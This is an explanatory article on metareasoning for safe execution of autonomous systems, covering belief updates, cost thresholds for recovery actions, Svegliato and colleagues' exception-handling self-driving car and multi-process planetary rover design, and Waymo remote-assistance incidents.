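# Metareasoning for safe task execution: detecting unsafe states and recovering with little interference

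## How a system can reason about its own task execution

Metareasoning is reasoning about reasoning. In artificial intelligence, the term covers methods a system uses to monitor and control its own planning and acting. Early work dealt mostly with computing time, such as how to decide when to stop a program that could improve its answer by running longer. Later work applied the same idea to safety. While a robot, vehicle or software agent carries out a planned task, a separate process monitors the execution and estimates whether it is still safe. If it is not, the process selects an action that returns the system to safety while interfering with the task as little as possible.

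According to *Safeguarding autonomous systems* (2022), a literature review, industry uses relatively few autonomous systems partly because it is hard to ensure their safety in unpredictable, open environments.

### Why a task model leaves things out

The task process is the part of a system that plans and acts to complete the assigned task. It often uses a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of making decisions step by step. An MDP lists the states the world can be in and the actions the system can take. It also gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward (in some versions a cost) for each step. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. Planning means computing a policy whose expected total reward is the highest possible or close to it.

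"Highest" here means highest according to the model. A delivery robot's MDP might have one state for each stretch of corridor and one action for each direction. If the MDP has no state for a wet floor, the best policy may send the robot across one at full speed, and more planning with the same model will not change that.

Engineers leave some hazards out of a system's model on purpose, because each hazard that can be present or absent doubles the number of states. Ten of them multiply the size of the model by 1,024. Svegliato, Wray and colleagues, in *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*, give this exponential growth as a reason why designers cannot simply extend the main model to cover everything that might go wrong. Other omissions come from ignorance. *Planning for execution monitoring on a planetary rover* describes terrain that is "largely unknown and often unknowable",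 with soft soil that a rover often cannot detect until it is in imminent danger. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, in a 2022 article, call incompleteness inevitable because there are practical limits both to specifying a model and to collecting data about an open environment. Even theoretically perfect path planners can fail, and *Metareasoning Strategies to Correct Navigation Failures of Autonomous Ground Robots* traces some of these failures to their interaction with the software for perception, mapping and goal planning.

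Better use of the sensors helps less than one might hope. When sensors are noisy, designers often use a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each one, given the state and the last action. The system cannot see the state directly, so it maintains a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and its policy maps beliefs to actions. After an action a and an observation ω, the old belief b gives way to a new belief b′:

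b′(s′) = η · O(a, s′, ω) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

The sum is the probability of arriving in state s′ before accounting for the observation. The factor O is the probability of that observation in s′, and η rescales the results so that they add up to one.

The belief update assigns probability only to states in the model, so a condition outside the model receives none, whatever the sensors report. Suppose a rover's model contains level ground and uphill ground, both firm, and the belief assigns each a probability of 0.5. The wheels then slip badly, which under the model has probability 0.001 on level ground and 0.004 uphill. The update raises the probability of uphill ground to 80%, although the real cause is soft soil, which the model does not include. The slip's overall probability under the model was only 0.0025, which hints at the problem, but the update divides this number out when it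 rescales the belief, and the policy does not use it. A separate process could use it to detect that the model may be wrong, though it would need some care, because rare events also happen when the model is correct.

### The task process and the meta-level

Cox and Raja (2008), in *Metareasoning*, set out the standard picture of metareasoning as a separate process. The ground level is the environment in which the system acts, the object level is the reasoning that selects actions, and the meta-level reasons about the object level. The meta-level receives information about the object level's reasoning, which they call monitoring, and sends back decisions about how that reasoning should proceed, which they call control. The picture is deliberately general. According to the *Review of Metareasoning*, people had applied the word to many different ideas and techniques, and Cox and Raja wrote their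 short manifesto to bring some consistency to the subject.

In safe task execution, the task process runs at the object level, and the meta-level may adjust, suspend or replace it. The monitor uses observations to assess whether execution is still safe. It usually needs readings from the environment as well as information about the planner, because the danger lies in the environment.

The monitor checks for exceptions, which are situations that break an assumption of the task process's model. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) gives a precise example of such a check in its evaluation of a robot planner over 165 full runs and 254,000 simulated trials. It counts an action as hazardous when the action is irreversible and is sent to the robot while at least one of its preconditions is false. For example, releasing cargo at a site would be hazardous if the plan assumed the site was empty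 but another machine was standing there. Reversible mistakes and proposals that the system holds back do not count. The evaluators could apply this test because the simulator holds the true state of the world. A rover on the Moon has no such record, so its monitor has to work from a belief about that state.

The meta-level's belief can be much smaller than the one a complete task model would require. In Svegliato and colleagues' design, the meta-level maintains a belief over a short list of exceptions, including "normal operation", and weighs the likelihood of each against the drawbacks of continuing or suspending the task. For example, their self-driving car can suspend its route and hand control to a routine written for one type of obstacle. The meta-level can work without the street map, and the obstacle routine without the destination. The design avoids the exponential growth by using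 several small models instead of one that covers every combination of their states.

The list of exceptions is itself a model that somebody wrote, so it will be incomplete. Svegliato and colleagues accept that some exceptions will always lie outside any model, and their system falls back on a human for any exception without its own routine. That is reasonable for a car with a driver in the seat, but a poor solution for a rover that has to wait many minutes for a signal from Earth.

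### From stopping a computation to watching an execution

The field began with the question of when further computation is worthwhile. Russell and Wefald's *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991) treated a computation as something to choose, like an action. Its value is the expected improvement in the decision minus the utility lost by computing. The typical application was an anytime algorithm, which always has a usable answer and improves it the longer it runs. In *Monitoring and Control of Anytime Algorithms* (2001), Hansen and Zilberstein studied when to interrupt such an algorithm. Because the rate of improvement is uncertain, the program has to check its progress, and their method accounts for the overhead of those checks. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), Lin, Kolobov and colleagues extended the problem to Markov decision processes (MDPs). At each step, their agent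 either follows its current policy or idles and plans further while its environment continues to change. A drone, for example, must stay aloft while it plans. The agent should think whenever acting now has a higher expected long-run cost than thinking first.

Lin and colleagues also proved that making this choice optimally is at most polynomially harder than the planning problem itself. They explained that this result is of little practical help because deciding how long to think takes time, deciding how long to spend on that decision takes more time, and so on without end. Their workable algorithms avoid this regress by assuming that the current step is the last chance to think, and they repeat the calculation at every step.

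Cox and Raja point out that a program can make this classical choice between thinking and acting without perceiving the world. Safety monitoring does require perception, so the move towards it changed the evidence the meta-level uses. The essay *Logic, self-awareness and self-improvement* described a "metacognitive loop", in which a system notices an anomaly, assesses it and guides a solution into place. The loop was meant to address brittleness, the tendency of automated systems to break down when circumstances differ from what their designers expected. In 2008, Cox and Raja still described monitoring as less well studied than control, and Svegliato and colleagues later found few attempts to use metareasoning to recover from exceptional situations. Work on the older question of when to think and when to act also continues. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) bases a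 training reward on Russell and Wefald's value of computation, so that language models adapt the amount of reasoning to the difficulty of the task. In *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) present an agent that learns when, where and how to think.

### When an intervention pays

A recovery action is an action or a change of settings meant to return the system to safety. Whether to take one depends partly on severity and interference. Severity is how bad the present or expected state is with respect to a safety concern, which is one named kind of danger, such as a steep slope. Interference is how much the recovery changes, delays or degrades the task. For example, slowing a rover down interferes less than parking it for the day. Some designs, including one planetary rover system, rank severity strictly ahead of interference.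 The simplest rule is to score both as penalties on a single scale.

Let p be the probability of harm if the task simply continues, L the loss if the harm occurs, c the cost of intervening, and q the chance that the recovery works. Carrying on has an expected cost of p·L. Intervening costs c for certain and leaves the harm in place when the recovery fails, so its expected cost is c + p·(1 − q)·L. Intervening is cheaper when

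p·q·L > c, or equivalently p > c / (q·L).

With L = 1000, c = 20 and a recovery that always works (q = 1), the threshold is 20/1000, or 2%. If the recovery works only 80% of the time (q = 0.8), the threshold rises to 2.5%. Both thresholds are far below 50%, so a system that waited until harm was more likely than not would intervene much too late.

Errors in the inputs make the threshold wrong. L is usually the hardest input to estimate, and the threshold is inversely proportional to it. With q = 1, a loss of 500 gives a threshold of 4% and a loss of 2000 gives 1%. The rule also leaves out any harm from the recovery itself. If braking hard might cause a rear-end collision, c should include the expected damage. Like the approximation that Lin and colleagues use, the rule treats the present moment as the only opportunity to act. In practice a system can wait for more evidence about p, but q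 may fall in the meantime. A rover that could certainly have backed out of soft soil a metre ago may now have one chance in five, and at q = 0.2 the threshold is 10%.

When hazards are rare, the probability p is lower than most people expect, even after an alarm. Suppose that 1 step in 1,000 is hazardous, and that the monitor raises an alarm on 95% of hazardous steps and 1% of safe ones. Over a million steps, the monitor detects 950 of the 1,000 hazardous steps, misses 50, and raises 9,990 false alarms on the 999,000 safe steps. Of the 10,940 alarms, 950 are real, or about 8.7%. This is the belief update from above with only two states. An alarm raises the probability of a hazard from 0.1% to about 8.7%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.005%.

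At a threshold of 2%, the system should act on every alarm, although about 91% of its interventions will be needless. Without an alarm it should carry on, since the probability of a hazard is then 0.005%, far below the threshold. Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends heavily on c. The table gives the totals for a million steps with L = 1000 and q = 1, when the system responds to every alarm. With no monitor, the 1,000 hazards would cause a total loss of 1,000,000.

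| Cost of one recovery (c) | Threshold for p | Cost of all recoveries | Loss from missed hazards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 54,700 | 50,000 | 104,700 |
| 20 | 2% | 218,800 | 50,000 | 268,800 |
| 100 | 10% | 1,094,000 | 50,000 | 1,144,000 |

At c = 100, the same monitor leaves the system worse off than having none, because the break-even recovery cost is about 87. Starting from the middle row, detecting every hazard with no change in false alarms would save a further 49,000, halving the false-alarm rate would save 99,900, and halving the recovery cost would save 109,400. These savings depend on the numbers chosen, and with a much larger L, missed hazards would account for most of the total cost. But when hazards are rare and false alarms are common, making recovery less disruptive can save more than making the detector more accurate.

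A second alarm can justify a disruptive recovery that the first did not. If another sensor with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the probability of a real hazard rises from 8.7% to about 90%, well above the 10% threshold in the last row. Independence is a strong assumption, since glare that causes a false alarm in one camera will probably cause one in the camera next to it. A second reading also takes time, which the system may not have. Slowing down is often a sensible response to a first alarm because it interferes little with the task if the alarm is false and gives the monitor time to check before the system resorts to a full stop.

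## A self-driving car that suspends its route to handle exceptions

In 2019, Svegliato and colleagues designed a self-driving car that plans its route on a map without obstacles. When something blocks the lane, the meta-level suspends the route until an obstacle routine has brought the car past. They call this kind of design an introspective autonomous system because it maintains a belief about whether its task model's assumptions still hold.

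### The route planner and the obstacle handlers

The task process, which the paper calls the regular process, solves a stochastic shortest path problem, an MDP with a start state, a goal state and a cost for every step. The solution is the policy with the lowest expected total cost of reaching the goal. Here the states are intersections, the actions are road segments, and the cost of a segment is its length. The model does not include other road users.

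An exception handler is a separate decision process with a model of one class of exception. The car has three automated handlers, one each for static, dynamic and erratic obstacles. A static obstacle, such as a parked car, stays in place permanently. A dynamic obstacle, such as a garbage truck on its round, repeatedly stops and goes. An erratic obstacle, such as a pedestrian wandering in the road, behaves unpredictably.

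All three handlers share a model with 40 states (5 × 2 × 2 × 2). Each state specifies the car's position relative to the obstacle (obstructed, passing, passing with caution, collision or unobstructed), whether the left lane is open, whether the right lane is open, and whether the obstacle is still blocking. The car can stop, edge forward, go, pass, or pass with caution. Each step has a cost of one unit until the car is past the obstacle. A collision or an endless wait is a dead end, where cost accumulates forever.

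The handlers differ only in the probability that the obstacle will stop blocking. If the obstacle clears with probability r at each step, waiting takes 1/r steps on average, or 100 steps at r = 0.01 and two steps at r = 0.5. Passing takes a few steps in either case. The static handler has a low probability, so it passes at once. The dynamic handler has a medium probability and passes with caution, and the erratic handler has a high probability and waits.

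As a fallback, a fourth handler transfers control to the human driver. It carries a high penalty so that the meta-level uses it sparingly. Svegliato and colleagues expected the car to rely on the driver less as engineers added handlers. They recommend writing each handler for a broad class of exceptions, so that a few handlers can cover many cases.

With 30 intersections and three obstacle problems, a single model of every combination would need 30 × 40³ = 1,920,000 states. The paper describes a POMDP of that size as beyond state-of-the-art solvers. The separate models have 166 states in total: 30 for the map, 120 for the three handlers and 16 for the meta-level. A fourth type of obstacle would increase the single model to 76.8 million states and the separate models to 210 in total.

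### Treating a whole process as one action

The meta-level is itself a POMDP. Its 16 states combine four waiting times (none, short, medium and long) with four exception values (none, static, dynamic and erratic). Two of its actions, waiting and edging forward, gather evidence. Each of the other five runs a whole process: the route planner, one of the three obstacle handlers, or the handover to the driver.

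To plan with such large actions, the meta-level needs a description of what each process tends to do, but not of how it does it. Four profiles provide this description. In the table, process p starts in state s = (w, e), where w is the waiting time and e is the exception, and returns control in state s′ = (w′, e′).

| Profile | Symbol | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Transition | τₚ(s, w′) | Probability that the waiting time is w′ afterwards |
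| Exception | ξₚ(s, e′) | Probability that exception e′ is present afterwards |
| Cost | ζₚ(s) | Expected cost of running the process from s |
| Indicator | ιₚ(s′, i) | Probability that the process emits status signal i on ending in s′ |

The profiles provide the three functions that a POMDP requires:

T(s, p, s′) = τₚ(s, w′) · ξₚ(s, e′)

R(s, p) = −ζₚ(s)

O(s′, p, i) = ιₚ(s′, i)

The meta-level can then use "run the static-obstacle handler" as an action in its plans, just as a route planner uses "turn left". The handler may be a computed policy or a set of rules from an expert, and engineers can replace it without redesigning the meta-level as long as they update the handler's profiles.

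Someone has to estimate those exception profiles, however, and they average over everything the meta-level's state leaves out. Suppose a handler gets past 99% of parked cars on wide streets and 60% on narrow ones, and three-quarters of streets are wide. Because the meta-level has no variable for street width, the handler's profile would give a success rate of about 89% for every street, which is somewhat too low for wide streets and far too high for narrow ones.

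The status signals are called indicators. The route planner can signal that the car has arrived, that the route is impossible, that a stationary obstacle is blocking the way, or that a moving one is. A handler signals success or some form of failure.

*Introspective Autonomous Vehicle Operational Management* (Svegliato, Witwicki and colleagues, 2020), a patent application on the same design, traces an example run step by step. The route planner drives for a fixed period, for example one second, and then emits an indicator. The first five indicators report normal operation and the sixth reports an exception. The meta-level updates its belief, suspends the route planner and starts an obstacle handler. In this example the handler ends with a failure signal, which it emits when it has no usable action left or when the remaining actions are too costly or too unlikely to work. The meta-level then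 tries the route planner again, since the situation may have changed. When an exception appears again, the meta-level hands control to a human.

The meta-level monitors the handlers much less closely than it monitors the route planner. While a handler runs, the meta-level does not update its belief, and the handler may have no external time limit. If the garbage-truck handler starts when the car is actually behind a road crew, the handler has to detect the mismatch itself. For this case, the patent application includes an optional "variance" signal, which reports that the exception persists and that the scene contains something the handler's model does not define.

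### From an ambiguous signal to a choice of handler

The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose an obstacle is unlikely at first, and the route planner then signals "blocking, not moving". The table shows the belief update, in which the products sum to 0.075 before rescaling. The last column repeats the update for a second identical signal, assuming the exception has not changed between the two.

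| Exception | Prior | Likelihood of the signal | Product | After one signal | After two signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Static | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.036 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Dynamic | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.012 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Erratic | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.009 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

After one signal, a static obstacle is the most likely explanation, but its probability is still slightly below one half. Whether the car should start the static handler then depends on how bad a mistake would be. The meta-level's policy divides the possible beliefs into regions, one for each process, and the profiles determine their boundaries.

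A rough version of one boundary is easy to calculate from times in the paper's experiment. The static handler needs 12.3 seconds. The driver needs about 30.7 seconds, made up of 14.7 to deal with the obstacle and 8 to transfer control in each direction. Let p be the probability that the obstacle is static. If it is not, assume that the handler wastes its 12.3 seconds, the driver then takes over, and the attempt adds expected harm worth D seconds. The handler is the cheaper choice when

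12.3 + (1 − p)(30.7 + D) < 30.7, or equivalently p > 1 − 18.4 / (30.7 + D).

With D = 0, the threshold is 40%, so the car should start the handler after the first signal. With D = 50, perhaps because the "parked car" might be a pedestrian, the threshold is 77%. At a belief of 48%, the car should not yet pass, and waiting a second may resolve the uncertainty.

The second signal may be weaker evidence than the table implies. A stationary garbage truck will probably still be stationary a second later. If the likelihood of the second signal for a dynamic obstacle is 0.95 instead of 0.40, the probability of a static obstacle reaches only 69%, below the 77% threshold. The waiting time in the meta-level's state can help, because designers can assign a long standstill a lower probability for a garbage truck than for a parked car.

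### The simulated route and the prototype

Svegliato and colleagues tested the design on a simulated route with 12 obstacles: three static, three dynamic, three erratic, and three that the car could not recognise and only the driver could handle. With the route planner alone, the car either collided or waited endlessly at all 12. Every version with the human-assistance handler completed the route without incident. The researchers then added the automated handlers one at a time.

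| Handlers available | Handovers to the driver | Share of time driven autonomously | Route time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human assistance only | 12 | 51.4% | 750.2 s |
| Adding the static handler | 9 | 60.3% | 700.0 s |
| Adding the dynamic handler | 6 | 72.0% | 649.8 s |
| Adding the erratic handler | 3 | 84.3% | 599.5 s |

The full set of handlers avoids nine handovers and saves 150.7 seconds, or about 16.7 seconds per handover. Nearly all of that is the time taken to transfer control to the driver and back, at 8 seconds each way. If transfers were instant, the route would take about 558 seconds with human help only and about 552 seconds with all the handlers. The automated handlers are therefore about as fast as the driver at getting past an obstacle, and their advantage is that they avoid the interruption. They would save much less time in a car that could transfer control in two seconds.

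The experiment shows little about how much the belief and the planning at the meta-level, the most distinctive part of the design, contribute. The baseline car had no handlers and was bound to fail, since its model contains no obstacles. A more informative baseline would have had the same handlers and a simple rule for choosing between them, such as always running the handler for the most likely obstacle. The paper also gives no rate of misidentified obstacles or false alarms, and the three handovers it reports simply match the number of unrecognised obstacles placed on the route.

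They also drove a full prototype on a real road, where it dealt with a parked car, a slow-moving car and an unpredictable pedestrian. This shows that the software can run on a vehicle with real sensors, but one demonstration with three types of obstacle gives little evidence of how often it would fail.

### What the robustness theorem covers

Svegliato and colleagues call a handler strong if it is certain to resolve a specific exception from every state. A conditionally strong handler is certain to do so from some states, and any other handler is weak. A system is robust if, for every exception that may arise in any state, it has a strong or conditionally strong handler that is certain to resolve it. They sketch a proof that all three obstacle handlers are strong and conclude that the car is robust.

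The theorem applies only to exceptions on the system's list. According to the patent application, a robust system may omit every exception for which it lacks a strong handler, so an engineer could make a system robust by deleting those exceptions from the list. The theorem does not cover the three unrecognised obstacles on the test route, and unlisted hazards need other methods.

The list contains a more serious problem. The sketch relies on two conditions for stochastic shortest path problems. Some policy must be certain to reach the goal, and every policy that might never reach it must have infinite expected cost. The second condition holds because costs keep accumulating in a dead end. The sketch justifies the first with the Stop action, on the grounds that a car that stops avoids every dead end and reaches the goal once the obstacle no longer blocks the way.

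Waiting works for a pedestrian who will eventually move on, but not for a static obstacle, which the paper defines as one that "remains stopped permanently". The car would wait behind it forever, which the paper counts as an incident.

The static handler does not wait, so a repaired proof could try to show that passing always succeeds. It would need two more assumptions. The first is that a neighbouring lane will eventually open. If a closed lane opens with probability 0.1 at each step, the chance that it is still closed after n steps is 0.9ⁿ, which approaches zero. But in a narrow street with a wall on each side, the probability of an opening is zero, so waiting does not help. The second assumption is that passing never causes a collision. If one attempt in a thousand does, no policy that depends on passing is certain to reach the goal, so the handler is not strong. It would count as weak,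 in the same class as a handler that never works, so the success probability in the exception profile is more useful in practice than these labels. The design already allows for imperfect handlers, since it includes a failure signal that a strong handler would never need.

The proof also assumes that a stopped car is safe, because no other vehicle in the obstacle model can run into a car that has chosen Stop. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other cars to swerve around them. Stopping in a freeway lane could be worse. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that when one of Aurora's driverless trucks requests human help and gets no reply, it carries out a safe manoeuvre "such as pulling safely off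 the freeway". The truck has to keep driving to reach a safe state, so a guarantee for it would have to cover the manoeuvre as well as the stop.

### When human help is slow or wrong

The paper assumes that the human-assistance handler always succeeds. In the experiment, a driver sits in the car and takes full control. The patent application also allows for remote operators, who may drive the car or only suggest actions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote staff who only suggest actions, which the driving system can use or reject. They answer specific requests and do not watch the cars continuously. In February 2026, about 70 people were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one person for every 43 vehicles.

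That ratio works only if the cars need help at different times, and during the San Francisco power cut many needed it at once. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses contributed to the congestion. The company temporarily paused the service.

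If each request occupies one person for 30 seconds, 70 people can answer 140 requests a minute. If requests arrive at twice that rate, the backlog will reach 1,400 after ten minutes, and a new request will take another ten minutes to reach a person. In the 2019 design, the human handler's cost profile does not depend on the length of the queue. A meta-level with that information might have the car cross the intersection cautiously instead of requesting confirmation, or pull over before reaching it.

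Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules to ensure backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure. Waymo's changes include sending its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively.

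Remote help can be wrong even when it is prompt. In January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in it stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car, which had been right to stop, drove past the bus. There was no crash.

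One safeguard is to treat a person's answer as evidence instead of as a resolution. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the car's belief gives a 95% probability to a school bus with active signals, and that remote staff answer such questions wrongly 1% of the time. After a "No", the probability is still

0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 16%.

If the loss from wrongly passing is 1000 and the loss from remaining stopped is 20, as in the earlier example, the car should wait or request a second opinion when the probability that passing is wrong exceeds 2%. The 2019 model could represent a fallible human handler with an exception profile whose success probability is below one and an indicator profile that includes false success signals.

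*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies, found that all seven claimed their systems would ignore dangerous advice. It cited the Austin incident as a reason to doubt this. None of the companies disclosed how often people intervene, so outsiders cannot compare their intervention rates with the three handovers on Svegliato and colleagues' route.

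In later work, systems learn when they need human help. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) proposes several levels of autonomy that differ in how people are involved. For example, a system might act alone, act after approval, or hand over control completely. It learns from people's responses which situations it can handle without an override, so it makes fewer unnecessary requests. Formally, *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) attaches a level of autonomy to every state and action of the task model, and finds the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that never use a forbidden level.

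This could help with a problem like Waymo's, whose confirmation requests dated from its early deployment and no longer suited the size of its fleet. But the system learns from human responses, so an agent who wrongly approves passing a school bus also gives it a wrong training example.

### One exception at a time

Svegliato and colleagues leave interacting exceptions to future work. The exception part of the meta-level's state takes exactly one value, so the belief can represent uncertainty about whether an obstacle is a parked car or a pedestrian, but not the presence of both. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car is an ordinary danger that involves both. The handler for static obstacles would pass and the handler for erratic obstacles would wait, but the meta-level can run only one of them.

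This restriction also accounts for much of the reduction in model size. The single model has 1.92 million states because it covers every combination of the three obstacle problems. A single model that allowed at most one obstacle at a time would need only 30 × (1 + 3 × 40) = 3,630 states. Ruling out combinations shrinks the model by a factor of about 530, and splitting it into separate models reduces the total by a further factor of 22.

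Exceptions can occur together in service. During the San Francisco power cut, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where a car had to handle both a dark signal and an officer's gestures. Treating the intersection as a four-way stop is right for a dark signal but may be wrong when an officer is directing traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reported in November 2026 that the company had issued a recall, carried out as a software update, partly because of problems at manually controlled intersections. In such cases, the meta-level needs both a handler for each condition and a way to reconcile the handlers' recommendations. Reconciling recommendations is the main problem in designs that run a separate process for each safety concern.

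## A planetary rover with a separate process for each safety concern

A planetary rover can face several dangers at once, and a precaution against one can make another worse. Svegliato, Basich and colleagues (2022), in *Metareasoning for Safe Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, designed a system for this situation. A task process works on the assigned task while several safety processes, each addressing one safety concern, run in parallel, and a conflict resolver arbitrates between them. The design accounts for both the severity of the safety concerns and the interference with the task.

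Mars rovers have run into different dangers. Spirit got stuck in soft sand in May 2009 and never left it, according to Universe Today's *When Should Robots Take Risks Exploring Other Worlds?* Opportunity went into hibernation during a planetary dust storm, and NASA declared its mission over in February 2019. Curiosity's wheels showed the first signs of breaking in March 2017, after years on rough ground. Precautions against these dangers can conflict, since a detour around sharp rocks may lead a rover through soft sand.

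### Processes that run alongside the task

In the self-driving car from 2019, Svegliato and colleagues interleaved the route planner with the exception handlers, so only one was in control at any time. The rover's task process and safety processes all run at once. The rover can slow down for a patch of soft soil without suspending its trip to the next rock, and it can respond to soft soil and dust together. As with the car, the separate models are far smaller than a single model of every combination would be.

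Earlier rover designs also separated their safety concerns. Tunstel's *Approximate Reasoning for Safety and Survivability of Planetary Rovers* describes a safety module with separate behaviours for managing tilt and traction. Both use fuzzy logic, in which a condition such as "steep" can be partly true. The module combines them with a neural network that assesses terrain quality from camera images. *The Story of Resilience, Part 4*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, instead recommends separating the part of a system that adapts to be more useful from the part that keeps the remaining risk acceptably low. It adds that a separate safety component is not always necessary or reasonable.

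### Dust and soft soil at the same time

Suppose a dust storm arrives while a rover is crossing soft soil. The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. The rover can keep its speed, slow down or stop. At its usual speed, it might hit a rock hidden from its cameras by the dust. But the longer it spends on the soft soil, the deeper its wheels sink. A severity of 1 means little danger, 2 means damage the rover can recover from, and 3 means the mission could end. Interference here means lost time, though for an aircraft it could be the size of the change to the pilot's command.

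| Setting | Interference | Dust severity | Traction severity | Worst severity | Summed severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Slow down | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Stop | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Slowing down is the best setting for dust alone, since it is as safe as stopping and interferes less, but for traction alone it is best to keep the current speed. The conflict resolver has to choose one setting for the whole rover.

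One option is a severity-first rule. Write sᵢ(a) for the severity of concern i under setting a, and c(a) for the interference. The rule picks the setting with the lowest worst severity,

M(a) = maxᵢ sᵢ(a)

and uses c(a) only to break ties. Slowing down has a worst severity of 2 and the other two settings have 3, so the rover slows down. Interference plays no part in this choice because there is no tie. If stopping had a traction severity of 2 instead of 3, slowing and stopping would have the same worst severity, and the rule would choose slowing because it interferes less.

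The resolver needs each safety process to rate every setting, not just name the best one. Suppose the dust severities were 3, 2 and 1 instead of 3, 1 and 1. The best setting for dust would then be to stop, the best for traction would still be to keep the speed, and either choice would leave one concern at severity 3. Slowing down would hold both at 2, but a resolver that received only the two best settings would not evaluate it.

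Svegliato and colleagues defined their system formally and gave two algorithms, one for a safety process's recommendations and one for the resolver's arbitration. They applied the system to planetary rover exploration and found it effective in simulation. The programmers of a simulation choose which dangers the rover meets and how soil and dust behave, so the result is better evidence for the arbitration than for the safety processes' ability to recognise danger on real ground.

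### Severity first or a weighted sum

Instead of a strict order, the resolver could put everything on one scale, as the threshold rule for recoveries did with the expected loss and the cost of intervening. It would then minimise

J(a) = Σᵢ sᵢ(a) + w · c(a)

where the weight w is the number of severity levels that one unit of interference is worth. In the example, J is 4 for keeping the speed, 3 + w for slowing down and 4 + 3w for stopping. With w below 1, the rover slows down. With w above 1, it keeps its speed and accepts a dust severity of 3, which could end the mission, to save one unit of time.

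That choice results largely from the severity scale. Adding levels treats the step from 2 to 3 as no worse than the step from 1 to 2, although only a 3 could end the mission. If engineers replace the three levels with estimated losses of 1, 10 and 1,000, keeping the speed scores 1,001 and slowing down scores 11 + w, so the rover slows down unless w exceeds 990. With losses this far apart, the sum will usually agree with the severity-first rule. But someone has to estimate the losses, whereas the severity-first rule needs only a ranking.

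Teams that write separate safety processes still need a shared definition of each severity level. Suppose the engineer who wrote the traction process used a finer scale and rated the three settings 1, 3 and 4 instead of 1, 2 and 3. Although the soil and the order of the settings are the same, keeping the speed and slowing down now both have a worst severity of 3, and the tie-break makes the rover keep its speed.

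The severity-first rule also ignores every concern except the worst. Suppose one setting leaves both dust and traction at severity 3, while another leaves dust at 3 and traction at 1. The rule treats these as equally safe and picks whichever interferes less. Comparing the second-worst severities before comparing interference would fix this.

False alarms are harder to deal with, because a single oversensitive process can determine what the rover does. If each safety process independently raises a false alarm on 1% of steps, ten processes produce at least one false alarm on 9.6% of steps, and thirty produce one on 26%. Under a severity-first rule, any of these could slow the rover down, so each new process covers another danger but also makes needless delays more common. A weighted sum lets the other ratings outweigh a false alarm, with the risk that they outweigh a real one too.

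A severity-first rule, applied literally, could keep a rover parked forever. This would happen if driving always had a severity of at least 2 and standing on firm ground had a severity of 1. In 2022, Miura, Wray and Zilberstein of UMass studied a general form of this problem, in stochastic shortest path problems with several costs in a strict order of priority. They established conditions under which the best policy is also certain to reach the goal, and gave the first heuristic search algorithm for such problems, which can find an optimal policy without examining a large part of the state space.

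A simpler remedy is to set an acceptable level of severity. The resolver discards every setting whose severity is above that level and picks the remaining setting with the least interference. With the level at 2, the parked rover can set off, and the rover in the dust storm still slows down. If every setting is above the level, the resolver can fall back on the one with the lowest severity.

*A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach* uses a limit of this kind, set by the user, for the probability of mission failure. It models a Mars rover's landing and subsequent drive as four stages of decisions, and searches for the manoeuvres that minimise driving while keeping the probability of failure below that limit. The method is meant to help engineers compare designs, such as a landing system that can steer further and a rover that can drive further.

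Such a bound can lead to a different choice among the rover's three settings than a strict order does. Suppose that the chance of losing the rover is 4% if it keeps its speed, 0.8% if it slows down and 0.5% if it stops. A strict order that first minimizes the chance of loss makes the rover stop, at an interference of 3, because stopping is 0.3 percentage points less risky than slowing down. A bound of 1% lets it slow down, and a bound of 5% lets it keep its speed. The bound has to reflect how often the rover takes such risks. A rover that accepts a 1% chance of loss at each of 100 independent decisions has about a 37% chance of surviving them all.

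### When the task comes first

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, in another UMass publication, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), reversed the priorities. Negative side effects are undesirable effects of a system's actions that its model leaves out. In one of the article's two approaches, the agent learns a penalty for these effects from human feedback or from its own exploration. The assigned task has priority over avoiding side effects, but a slack parameter lets the agent give up a limited amount of task reward. If V* is the highest possible expected reward for the task and V(π) is the expected reward of policy π, the agent considers only policies for which

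V* − V(π) ≤ δ

where δ is the slack. From these policies, it chooses one that keeps the penalty for side effects as low as possible.

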